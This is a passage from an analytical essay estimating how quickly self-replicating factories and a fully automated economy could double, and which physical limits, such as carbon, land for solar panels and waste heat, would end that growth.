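The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay sacrifices more growth when the system is growing faster. For a = 1 per year and τ = 0.5 years, the solution is about 0.70 per year, since exp(−0.70 × 0.5) is also about 0.70. The half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 8.3 months to 11.8.

The next table gives doubling times in months for other values.

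| Growth rate without delay (per year) | No delay | Half-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.5 |

Equipment that is ten times as productive makes the economy grow ten times as fast if there are no delays, but less than four times as fast if there is a half-year delay. A very fast-growing system would therefore gain more from shortening its construction times than from further improving its machines.

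Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between installing materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials on the first day and others just before the opening. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months. In his main calculation, he more cautiously assumes an average delay of six months for buildings, equivalent to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Even with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy he models would double in about 1.5 years, before accounting for consumption.

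### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants, like the two-good economy with 90 machines in the workshop and 10 in the mill. The second part of Binder's series uses a simpler model, with 71 sectors, to estimate how long it would take to reach the right mix. A planner decides each sector's output and investment but cannot let consumption fall below its present level.

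Machinery and basic metals could double within months, because the present economy makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity would take longer to double, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output. Every other industry needs energy, so growth in electricity output is probably the best single measure of how far the whole economy has expanded.

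If all plants run emergency hours, there are no delays and the economy reinvests as much as possible, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. If the economy reinvests at most half its output and new equipment takes half a year to enter service, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder summarises this as about four years for the first doubling of electricity and two for the next. With 30 per cent reinvestment and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

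Converting existing buildings and machinery would save at most a few months. Most produce things people need, and much of the remainder is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output would not help, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster.

In the model, AI and robots can do every job from the first day, so it leaves out the time engineers would need to adapt factories and any delay from hesitant investors. But the economy may already have shifted towards robots and data centres by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition.

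### Changing the methods

Manufacturers chose today's methods to suit expensive workers and cheap borrowing. If robot labour were cheap and the economy doubled every year, other methods would be better. The third part of the series estimates how much faster the economy could grow using only existing or past methods.

The most reliable gain comes from removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Removing them gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, assuming construction and delivery as fast as the best current examples and no permit delays. Binder then considers three less certain changes. Average plants could catch up with the best ones. Engineers could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful when the economy will soon be thousands of times larger. Industries could also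 use more robots and less specialised machinery. All the changes together give a growth rate of 1.3 to 1.4 per year, or a doubling time of about six months.

Older production methods could raise the growth rate further. Over the past seventy years, American industry has mostly replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the equipment needed per unit of output. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more machinery.

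To estimate the gain, Binder treats the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as separate islands. Each island uses its own methods but can trade comparable goods, such as electricity and aluminium, with the others. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers. If the islands trade only the most easily compared goods and spend nothing on human workers, the combined economy grows at 1.12 per year. The most optimistic combination reaches 1.84.

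His central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper half of that range is much less secure than the results for 2017. It depends on comparing machinery from different decades by inflation-adjusted price, which may miss differences in what the machines can do. It also depends on estimates of how cheaply engineers could build short-lived equipment, which come from the AI model Claude, not from tests of actual designs. Consumption would lengthen these doubling times, as in the first part.

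### Another estimate of about a year

In 2025, before Binder published his series, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought used two simpler methods and also estimated that the number of robots could initially double in about a year.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures in billions). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value, or about 17 months to double if their output were immediately reinvested. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because automated factories could run at night and better management could raise productivity.

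The second method calculates how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as long and twice as productively would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over many years. A robot population that doubled every few months would have to build new factories much sooner and pay extra to build them quickly. Including these costs raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management lowers it to about one year.

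The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him and a colleague for suggesting the first method, and both estimates rely on American government data. They put less weight on the second method. The appendix to their note also ends less confidently, with an initial doubling time "on the order of a few years".

Older figures of one year provide no support at all, because Moore and the NASA team both assumed that time instead of calculating it.

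Several readers thought Forethought's estimates were too slow. One argued that the note underrated what superintelligence could design, and another argued that a superintelligence would skip large robots and go straight to molecular machines. Davidson replied that the note assumes AI no better than the most capable humans, but he accepted that development might skip the robot stage. He also pointed out that the estimate is too fast in one respect, because it assumes that all output is reinvested. At today's reinvestment rate of about 20 per cent, doubling would take five times as long.

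### Smaller machines work faster

Carl Feynman gets a much shorter doubling time for his Autofac by shrinking the machines. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* begins with an ordinary machine shop. He estimates from the weight and price of the shop's tools that one machinist would need about a year to build another shop, and a professional machinist agreed.

He then makes everything one-fifth as long, which turns a full-size shop weighing 6,250 kilograms into a 50-kilogram Autofac. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed, it crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time. In general, a machine N times smaller in length finishes each part N times faster. The part weighs N³ times less, so the machine processes less metal per hour, but N times as much relative to its own weight.

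Shrinking the shop cuts the one-year doubling time by a factor of five, and working without rest cuts it by another factor of four. Clumsy robot arms then double the remaining time, bringing it to about five weeks.

Smaller machines need more power for their weight. Another reader of Forethought's note estimated that machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and typically uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram when running. These figures give a copying time of between four months and three years. An Autofac that draws 3 kilowatts uses 60 watts per kilogram, which adds up to 100 megajoules per kilogram in 19 days. Five weeks is therefore plausible on energy grounds, if something else supplies the electricity.

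The scaling has exceptions. Electric motors take up a larger share of a smaller machine, and small ovens, like small batches of molten steel, lose heat faster. Shrinking the factory doesn't speed up its chemical reactions or its control software. Feynman thinks the motors and oven are minor problems in a machine shop, and he is probably right, but heat and chemistry are a much larger part of a factory that starts from rock and seawater.

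A miniature factory makes miniature parts. Feynman's solution is to multiply the smallest machines first, then have them build larger ones in several steps. Since copying time increases with size, most of the doubling should happen at the smallest scale.

His five-week figure covers only the machine shop, not the time needed to expand the industries that supply it. The omission hardly matters for the first few thousand Autofacs, since the world economy can easily supply them. Later, growth would slow to the speed at which mines, steel mills and chip plants could expand.

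### What fast-breeding organisms show

Living things can multiply much faster than any of these industrial estimates. Some bacteria double within hours. Forethought puts the doubling time at about six weeks for rats in good conditions and a few days for fruit flies. At 29°C a fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies could become about 200 in eight days.

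These examples show that a complicated object can copy itself quickly, even one with a brain. But fruit flies start with food that other organisms have already made, which is like a factory finding motors and circuit boards lying on the ground. The reader who estimated 100 megajoules per kilogram for machinery estimated only about 1 megajoule per kilogram for such animals, because their food already contains sugars and amino acids.

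Plants are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from simple substances. Duckweed, a tiny plant that floats on ponds, doubles in about 1.3 to 4.5 days using sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. It is the closest living equivalent of Moore's artificial plant, and it shows that a self-copying system can double within days on such inputs.

Duckweed has an easier task than a factory. It is thin and soft, contains hardly any metal, and only has to make more duckweed. An industrial system has to heat furnaces and make steel shafts, so it needs materials that withstand high temperatures and large forces. It also needs machines that can produce many different goods.

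The speed at which organisms reproduce does not set a firm upper or lower limit for machines. Forethought originally suggested days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doubling. When a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. He said that engineers might do better than evolution, or that a system able to rebuild the whole economy might have to double more slowly than fruit flies do.

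### Would energy and raw materials become too expensive?

A common objection is that cheap robots would only make everything else scarce. One critic of Forethought's note argued that the prices of energy and raw materials "will skyrocket" once robot factories start buying them, and that new mines take far too long to open. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate, finds that people who make bottleneck arguments like this one usually don't say how much the bottleneck would slow growth.

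Binder's model allows an estimate of the doubling time. Growth depends on how much equipment it takes to extract a tonne of ore, not on the ore's price. If high demand raises prices, a larger share of new machines can go to the mines. If ore quality falls, each tonne takes more machines to extract, and growth slows.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore multiplies the equipment needed for mining. It starts from a growth rate of 0.79 per year at emergency hours, or one doubling every 10.5 months.

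| Sector affected | Growth if it needs 5 times the equipment | Growth if it needs 20 times the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Metals have little effect on growth because mining them is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that mining copper and similar metals would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and mining iron about one and a half times as much. Together these increases would reduce growth by only about 0.02 per year.

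The objection is stronger for energy. If oil and gas needed 20 times as much equipment, the doubling time would be three years. An economy could avoid this slowdown by switching to electricity from other sources. At projected 2030 costs, solar power with four hours of battery storage would allow growth of 0.45 per year and nuclear power 0.50, so the economy would double in about 1.5 years with either. Much lighter solar panels, if engineers can make them, would shorten the doubling time for solar.

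Slow mine construction also matters less than the critic suggests. He put exploration at more than a decade, planning and permits at 1.8 years, and construction and start-up at 2.6 years. Davidson answered that mines do not have to double every year if each round of construction is large enough. An economy doubling yearly could open eight times its previous mining capacity every three years.

That approach leaves a lot of equipment idle in unfinished mines. At a growth rate of 0.55 per year, equipment that waits 2.6 years counts about four times as much as equipment that works immediately. If this applied to all mining, oil and gas, Binder's figures imply that growth would fall from 0.79 to about 0.55 per year and the economy would double in 15 months. This estimate already accounts for the very high interest rates the critic expected, because the model compounds each delay at the economy's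 own growth rate. But it assumes that companies know where to dig. If they first had to spend ten years exploring, growth would be much slower until they had found enough ore.

### From a whole economy to one factory

All of Binder's figures describe a whole economy that can use the best mines, build each plant at an efficient size and move goods between them. A self-contained coastal factory has none of these advantages but does have some others, so its doubling time could be shorter or longer than a year.

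A small self-replicating factory grows more slowly than the growth equation predicts, because it has to build some equipment that is larger than it needs. The equation assumes that any industry can operate at any scale, so that a thousandth of a steel mill makes a thousandth of the steel. Suppose the smallest possible steel mill in the two-good economy is twice the necessary size, so half its machines are always idle. Building one machine a year then occupies three machines instead of two. Growth falls from 0.4 to 0.23 per year, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 years to three. A factory with hundreds of such processes could grow far more slowly, unless it became large enough to keep all its equipment in use.

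Binder's mining table only goes up to 20 times today's equipment, but getting a tonne of iron from seawater would require processing billions of times as much raw material as getting it from ore. A factory restricted to air and seawater would therefore need entirely different machines, so his results do not apply to it.

Iron is much easier to get from ordinary ground than copper. Soil with 5 per cent iron requires roughly 6 to 13 times as much digging as typical ore, and Binder's figures suggest that this would cause only a modest slowdown. Ordinary rock contains about a hundredth as much copper as today's ore. The copper atoms are also locked inside common minerals, which may raise the energy needed per tonne by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

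People disagree about whether a simpler set of products would shorten the doubling time. In the comments on *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, Feynman argued that the point of simplifying is to shorten the copying time. A critic replied that simpler substitutes work less well, which would make the factory less efficient than the economy it replaces.

The critic is right that, in von Neumann's theory, removing available methods can never raise the maximum growth rate, because an economy with more methods could ignore the extra ones. But the official tables record what firms actually buy, including office rent and legal advice, rather than the fastest way to copy industrial equipment. A factory designed for replication could leave out such purchases, as Binder's third set of calculations does, and add methods that ordinary firms have no reason to use, such as miniature machine tools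 or solar panels that last one year.

Keeping everything on one site also saves time and materials, because parts do not spend weeks in ships or warehouses and power lines can be short. In Binder's model, eliminating an average equipment delay of about five weeks raises growth slightly, from 0.75 to 0.79 per year. Repeating one standard design should help more if it shortens construction, because construction delays are longer.

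A compact factory that uses present technology and mines ordinary ground would probably take longer than a year to double. The savings from shorter transport are too small to make up for idle equipment and poor ore. Miniature machines could reverse this, but only if the whole system, including its furnaces and chemical works, benefits from being small. Nobody has made an input-output table for such a factory, because nobody has a complete list of its parts and processes.

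A factory that starts from a seed also needs many more doublings than an automated economy to reach the same size, because the economy would begin with all of today's mines and power stations. People have made about 1.1 trillion tonnes of buildings, roads, machines and other objects, according to a reader of Forethought's note. A 100-tonne seed would have to double about 33 times to match that mass. This would take about 33 years with a doubling time of one year, or 11 years with a doubling time of four months. Starting with a thousand seeds would save only about ten doublings.

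## Would growth keep speeding up, or only compound?

When factories copy themselves exactly, their number grows exponentially. It can become enormous, but the time it takes to double stays the same. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Growth can head towards such a point only if the proportional growth rate rises as the system gets larger.

One formula covers both cases:

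dK/dt = a·K^(1+ε)

K is the stock of productive equipment as a multiple of the starting stock, and a is the initial growth rate. The growth rate at any later time is a·K^ε, so ε (epsilon) measures how much size speeds up growth. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the growth rate doubles after every 1/ε doublings of K, and K becomes infinite at time

t = 1/(a·ε)

Suppose a is 0.7 per year, which would mean doubling about once a year without acceleration, and ε is 0.2. The first doubling then takes 0.92 years, or 11 months, and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the last. Because the doublings keep shortening at this rate, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the formula reaches infinity after about 7.1 years.

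No real system could follow the formula all the way to infinity. A system grown from a 100-tonne seed would outweigh the Earth about seven hours before that point. Any fixed construction lag would also keep the stock of equipment finite, because equipment entering service today can only come from the finite stock that existed when work on it began. After 30 doublings, the formula gives a doubling time of under six days, but the doubling time would be about eight weeks if new equipment always took half a year to enter service.

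Growth can also speed up forever without becoming infinite at any date. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models, describes robots that double in number one year and triple the next, because steady technical progress keeps raising the number of machines each machine can build. Such growth eventually overtakes any exponential. For real factories, the important quantities are the size of ε and the number of doublings it lasts.

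### Learning by doing

The most familiar possible source of ε is practice. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time total production doubled. Wright's law generalises this to a constant percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. If the machine time needed to build a factory falls in the same way, factories copy themselves faster. A 13 per cent fall per doubling corresponds to an ε of 0.2.

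Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which means an ε between 1 and 0.2. They had no trustworthy data on robots, so they relied mainly on data from other industries. Their figures come mostly from productivity data collected by Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020).

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Equivalent ε |
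|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 1–0.1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 1–0.4 |
| Energy | 2–10 | 0.5–0.1 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 0.5–0.2 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 0.5–0.1 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 0.33 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 5 |
| Robots (an investment firm's figure, without raw data) | 1 | 1 |

The value of ε makes a large difference. With an initial growth rate of 0.7 per year, ten doublings take 9.9 years without learning, 7.1 years if ε is 0.1, 5.4 years if 0.2, and 1.4 years if 1.

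These figures may overstate how much practice would speed up copying. They measure cost, and much of the fall in industrial costs has come from saving labour, which would not help a factory that employs nobody. Binder's calculations suggest that American production methods have become worse at reproducing their own equipment since 1947, even as goods became cheaper. This is partly because engineers had little reason to work on the problem. As Trammell and Korinek explain, firms gain most from making the scarcest input more productive, and that has been labour. Once machines can do all the work, firms would gain more from making machines that produce more machines, so the historical record could also understate how much copying would speed up.

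Wright's law also depends on everything an industry has ever made. Companies have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, according to Forethought, so total production can double many times in a few years. Steelmaking has a much longer history, so a 100-tonne seed using ordinary steelmaking would have to double more than 25 times before its output added much to the industry's experience. Improvements could come sooner in anything new about the seed's design, such as how to fit so many processes into one plant.

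Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate their learning curves to 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. They estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power that many. By that point, even the slow end of their range would reduce an initial doubling time of a year to a few days. But learning curves flatten as a process approaches its physical limits. In the best iron and aluminium plants, for example, practice could reduce energy use by at most about half.

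### Research by a growing workforce

Factories could also improve because somebody studies them and designs better ones. Economists usually describe this with an equation for the growth rate of technology, A, given a research workforce L:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The ratio λ/β measures how much extra research eventually raises productivity. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about one third for the American economy, so doubling the research workforce eventually leaves productivity about 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Trammell and Korinek also report an estimate of three fifths, which allows for the decline in researchers' average ability as the profession has grown. Machine researchers could avoid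 this decline, since their owners could copy the best one.

If machines take over research but people still do the production, growth explodes only if the ratio exceeds one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The estimate of one third for the whole economy is far too low, and progress would fade as each discovery took more research than the last.

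The condition is much weaker if machines do the production too. More factories can then build more researchers, even if each researcher discovers less, and in Trammell and Korinek's model any positive ratio is enough to make growth explosive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that AI research cannot keep accelerating with a fixed population of automated researchers, however capable they become. Self-copying factories would avoid this limit because they could keep building more researchers. If the research workforce grew in step with the factories, a ratio of one third would give an ε of roughly 0.2 to 0.33, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range. This is weak confirmation because their figure for the whole economy comes from the same data.

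### Increasing returns to scale

A system has increasing returns to scale if doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. A growing group of factories would have increasing returns while its furnaces became larger and its idle equipment came into use, but these returns would end once every plant reached an efficient size.

Designs are a more lasting source of increasing returns. A better pump design costs the same to develop whether one factory uses it or a million do. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu combine this with the research equation. They write output as Y = A·K^b, where K now includes the machines that replace workers. Growth is faster than exponential if

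λ/β + b > 1

With a research ratio of 0.32, growth could accelerate even with b as low as 0.68. At that value, doubling the machines would raise output by only 60 per cent, but research would make up the difference.

Scarce natural resources could slow growth. Trammell and Korinek note that land and other natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income. If their share stayed at 5 per cent, b would be 0.95 and, for factories with a fixed design, ε would be −0.05. The growth rate would then halve every 20 doublings. Learning at 0.2 would more than offset this, leaving a net ε of about 0.15, so growth would still speed up. But the resource share might rise if the factories used up the most easily extracted resources.

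### The economists' debate

Economists in this debate usually define explosive growth as at least 30 per cent a year, about ten times the normal rate. An economy can meet this definition without accelerating. At a steady 30 per cent, it doubles every 2.6 years, which is slower than most of the previous section's estimates for a fully automated economy.

In one of their arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu assume no new technology and no increasing returns. They estimate that the hardware and electricity for an AI system that does one person's work might cost about $15,000. An economy that invested at least 20 per cent of its output could then expand its workforce fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. The result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If it takes ten times their central estimate, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. They put the odds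 of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

The most detailed recent argument for slower growth concerns tasks that machines cannot yet do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of essential tasks, so the scarcest ones, or "weak links", limit total output. In one calculation, machines become infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that make up a third of the economy, but output rises by only 18 per cent because the other two thirds have not improved.

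They then simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If the whole economy continues its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this extreme case, the explosion takes about four decades because the last weak links must be automated first. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

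These results depend on how easily people and machines can move to the remaining tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at nine tenths of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which both sides consider plausible. Jones and Tonetti's simple formula, which moves no one to the remaining tasks, gives a tenfold increase in output. Erdil and Besiroglu move the freed workers and equipment to the remaining tenth and get a hundredfold increase. If that increase took ten years, growth would average 58 per cent a year, but it would stop once everyone had moved.

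The speed of automation is just as contentious. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research sectors that improve one another while rising output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough, a condition very close to what Jones and Tonetti doubt.

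Another objection is that growth depends on one scarce input. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every task essential to growth, including physical work and science. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, or about a third faster if automated research has the returns that Bloom and colleagues estimated. Growth does not reach a singularity because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate set outside the model. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people will remain a bottleneck however much computing power there is.

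For self-replicating factories, both objections concern closure, or whether the factories can supply everything they need. A task that only people can do limits growth just as an imported part with a fixed annual supply does. Restrepo's result changes if the factories make their own chips, because computing power then rises with output and the formula with a positive ε applies again. The economists who expect slow growth mostly doubt that the economy will soon be fully automated. Their models give little reason to think that growth would stay at a constant rate in a system that already supplied all its own inputs and could still improve its technology.

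### Fixed designs and changing ones

A factory that copies a fixed design can grow at most exponentially. Practice and research don't speed up its growth, because each copy follows the same instructions as the last. Growth may speed up a little at first as the factory fills idle equipment, and it will slow down as good sites and materials run short. The owners can predict the factory's growth fairly well from one measured copying time.

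Growth could speed up if the factory's design can change, whether the new designs come from human engineers or from AI. Older copies would not need rebuilding, because about half of a growing population dates from the latest doubling, so better designs would soon predominate. Testing would take longer, because the only sure way to find out whether a new version can copy itself is to let it make a copy, so each full test takes at least one copying time. A large population could test many changes at once, but changes that build on one another would have to be tested in sequence.

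Improvement would matter even if it stopped early. A 100-tonne seed that kept doubling about once a year would match the mass of everything people have built in 33 years. If it started at that rate but ε stayed at 0.2 throughout, with no construction lag, it would take just over seven years. If learning stopped after the first ten doublings, the factories would then double every three months, and the whole process would take 11 years.

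## Which physical limits would end the growth?

When growth is exponential, a supply that looks almost untouched may be only a few doublings from running out, so the table gives each limit as a number of doublings from today. The energy doublings start from the roughly 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) that people now use, and the material doublings start from the 1.1 trillion tonnes of things people have made.

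| Limit | Amount | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon in the air | 0.9 trillion tonnes | 0.9 |
| Carbon dissolved in the sea | 38 trillion tonnes | 5.1 |
| Solar panels on all dry desert | 1,000 TW | 5.6 |
| Added heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1,200 TW | 5.9 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 TW | 8.2 |
| Added heat that warms the Earth by 6°C | 10,000 TW | 9 |
| Solar panels on all land and sea | 20,000 TW | 10 |
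| Added heat that brings the surface to boiling point | 220,000 TW | 13 |
| Matter in the asteroid belt | 2.4 million trillion tonnes | 21 |
| Matter in Mercury | 330 million trillion tonnes | 28 |
| Total output of the Sun | 380 trillion TW | 44 |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on growth in AI, distinguishes a limit on a system's total size from a limit on how much it can add each year. The stock of carbon is a limit of the first kind, while the flow of sunlight limits yearly additions, as does a fixed annual supply of imported parts.

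### Carbon from the air

A factory that used only air and seawater would probably build much of its machinery from carbon. At today's concentration of about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the air holds roughly 900 billion tonnes of carbon. If a 100-tonne seed grew into machines made entirely of carbon, they would weigh 430 billion tonnes after 32 doublings, nearly half of that supply, and the next doubling would take almost all the rest.

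Removing the first 320 billion tonnes or so of carbon from the air might be welcome, because it would return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Removing a little over 500 billion tonnes would lower it to the level of the last ice age, at which many plants grow only about half as well as they do now. If the machine population doubled every year, carbon dioxide would fall from the first level to the second in about eight months. The sea and soils would replace some of the carbon, but the deep ocean exchanges carbon with the air only over centuries.

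The sea contains about 40 times as much carbon as the air, according to Freitas (2000). In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, he asked how quickly microscopic self-copying machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves, which he called ecophagy. His figure for the air, 520 billion tonnes, was about a third too low even for 2000, because he treated a share by volume as a share by mass. The sea would allow about four more doublings than the air, but it is not a separate reserve, because if factories took carbon out of surface water, the water would absorb more carbon dioxide from the air.

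Factories that dig can get far more carbon than the air holds. Freitas estimates that carbonate rocks such as limestone contain about 10 million billion tonnes. Thin solar panels would also need little carbon. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a solar power system covering all the world's land would contain only 22 billion tonnes. The carbon in the air becomes a tight limit when factories use it for frames, pipes and housings, which they could make from rock or metal instead.

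### Acid, brine and spoil

Seawater contains enough magnesium for more than ten doublings of everything people have made. But a factory that extracts it using sodium hydroxide made by passing a current through brine would also produce about 2.9 tonnes of chlorine for each tonne of magnesium. The usual way to dispose of that much chlorine would be to combine it with hydrogen, which gives hydrochloric acid. Making 1.1 trillion tonnes of magnesium would leave enough acid to use up all the natural alkalinity in the top 100 metres of the ocean. The water would then release its dissolved carbon dioxide into the air.

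The factory could neutralise the acid with crushed olivine. But the olivine would contain as much magnesium as the factory had taken from the sea, so the factory could have used olivine as its magnesium source instead.

Making fresh water, the product Moore favoured, leaves brine. A desalination plant that recovers half its intake returns the other half at twice the salt concentration. This brine is denser than seawater, so it can spread over the seabed, harm animals that cannot tolerate the salt, and keep oxygen from reaching them. The intake pipes also kill eggs and larvae. The ocean as a whole could dilute the salt easily, so brine mainly limits how closely plants can be spaced along a coast.

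Digging for iron would damage the land instead. To get 1.1 trillion tonnes of iron from soil that is 5 per cent iron, factories would have to process 22 trillion tonnes, equivalent to stripping the whole Sahara to a depth of about one and a half metres.

Short-lived equipment adds to the waste. At 1,000 TW, Binder's one-year panels would contain about 61 million tonnes of lead. If recyclers lost 1 per cent of it at each replacement, 600,000 tonnes a year would escape. Organic cells would avoid this problem.

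### Room for the panels

Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that solar panels, crops, wild plants and plankton together use about 0.5 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs. He expects solar farms to compete with nature for land and other resources long before light runs short. He calculates that if solar power kept growing at its present rate, by about 2070 it would absorb more light than the whole planet receives.

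The driest deserts cover about 25 million square kilometres. Panels like Binder's, which produce 40 watts per square metre, would supply 1,000 TW if they covered that area. That is between five and six doublings from today's energy use. Using all other land as well would add fewer than three doublings and leave no room for farms, forests or cities.

The shallow seas over the continental shelves cover about as much area as the deserts and are closer to a coastal factory's pumps, but they also support most of the world's fisheries. Marine plankton capture about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year, roughly as much as wild land plants. Plankton under an unbroken field of panels would stop growing, and the animals that depend on them would starve or leave.

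Floating panels with wide gaps between them might do less harm. In much of the ocean, plankton run short of nutrients such as iron before they run short of light, so covering a tenth of the surface might reduce their growth by less than a tenth. Nobody seems to have tested this over a large area. The ocean far from land has less life to disturb, but panels there would have to survive storms.

Once the panels fill the available area, annual output stops growing. Freitas described this case in his "gray lichens" scenario, in which replicators made from rock cover all the land. He assumed that they would collect 6,000 TW of sunlight and use 100 megajoules to build each kilogram of new machinery. At that rate, their output could reach about 1.9 trillion tonnes a year, more than the mass of everything people have made, but it would not grow further.

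Shading would end exponential growth in the air too. Freitas also considered microscopic machines that float in the atmosphere, feed on its carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. He estimated that they would block one another's light after using only about 0.2 per cent of the air's carbon. Their growth would then become linear, and converting the rest of the carbon would take 72 days instead of a few hours.

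### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today this amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. Greenhouse gases currently add about 2.7. For an amount of added heat Q, in watts per square metre, the warming is approximately

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins and 238 is the sunlight it absorbs per square metre. At 1,200 TW, Q is about 2.4 and the warming is 0.7°C. This is probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. When Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations for industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. With the feedbacks that climate scientists usually expect, 1,200 TW might eventually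 warm the planet by about 2°C.

Three more doublings would raise the warming given by the simple formula to 6°C, which could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to some ecological models. Balbi and Lingam's other threshold is 42°C of warming, at which the planet might start to lose its oceans to space. A civilisation growing at the 1 per cent a year they consider would take centuries to reach that threshold, which is about 12 doublings away, while factories that doubled every year would take about 12 years.

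These figures apply to energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, as in coal or uranium. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add heat only if they are darker than the surface they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add at most about 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power on a planet as reflective as the Earth. But they assume that the panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power.

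Real panels are less efficient, and they add more heat on bright ground. Suppose desert sand reflects 35 per cent of sunlight, while a panel reflects 10 per cent and turns 20 per cent into electricity. The panel then absorbs an extra 1.25 watts for every watt it delivers. Even allowing for reflected light that the air would have absorbed, filling the deserts with panels could warm the planet about as much as getting the same power from nuclear reactors. The sea reflects only about 6 per cent, so floating panels would add almost no heat. This is a strong reason for a solar-powered factory to expand over water, despite the harm to marine life.

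Taking a factory's carbon from the air would also offset some of the heat. Returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level would cool the Earth about as much as 1,200 TW of added heat would warm it. This offset would work only once, and doubling energy use from 1,200 TW would add another 1,200 TW of heat.

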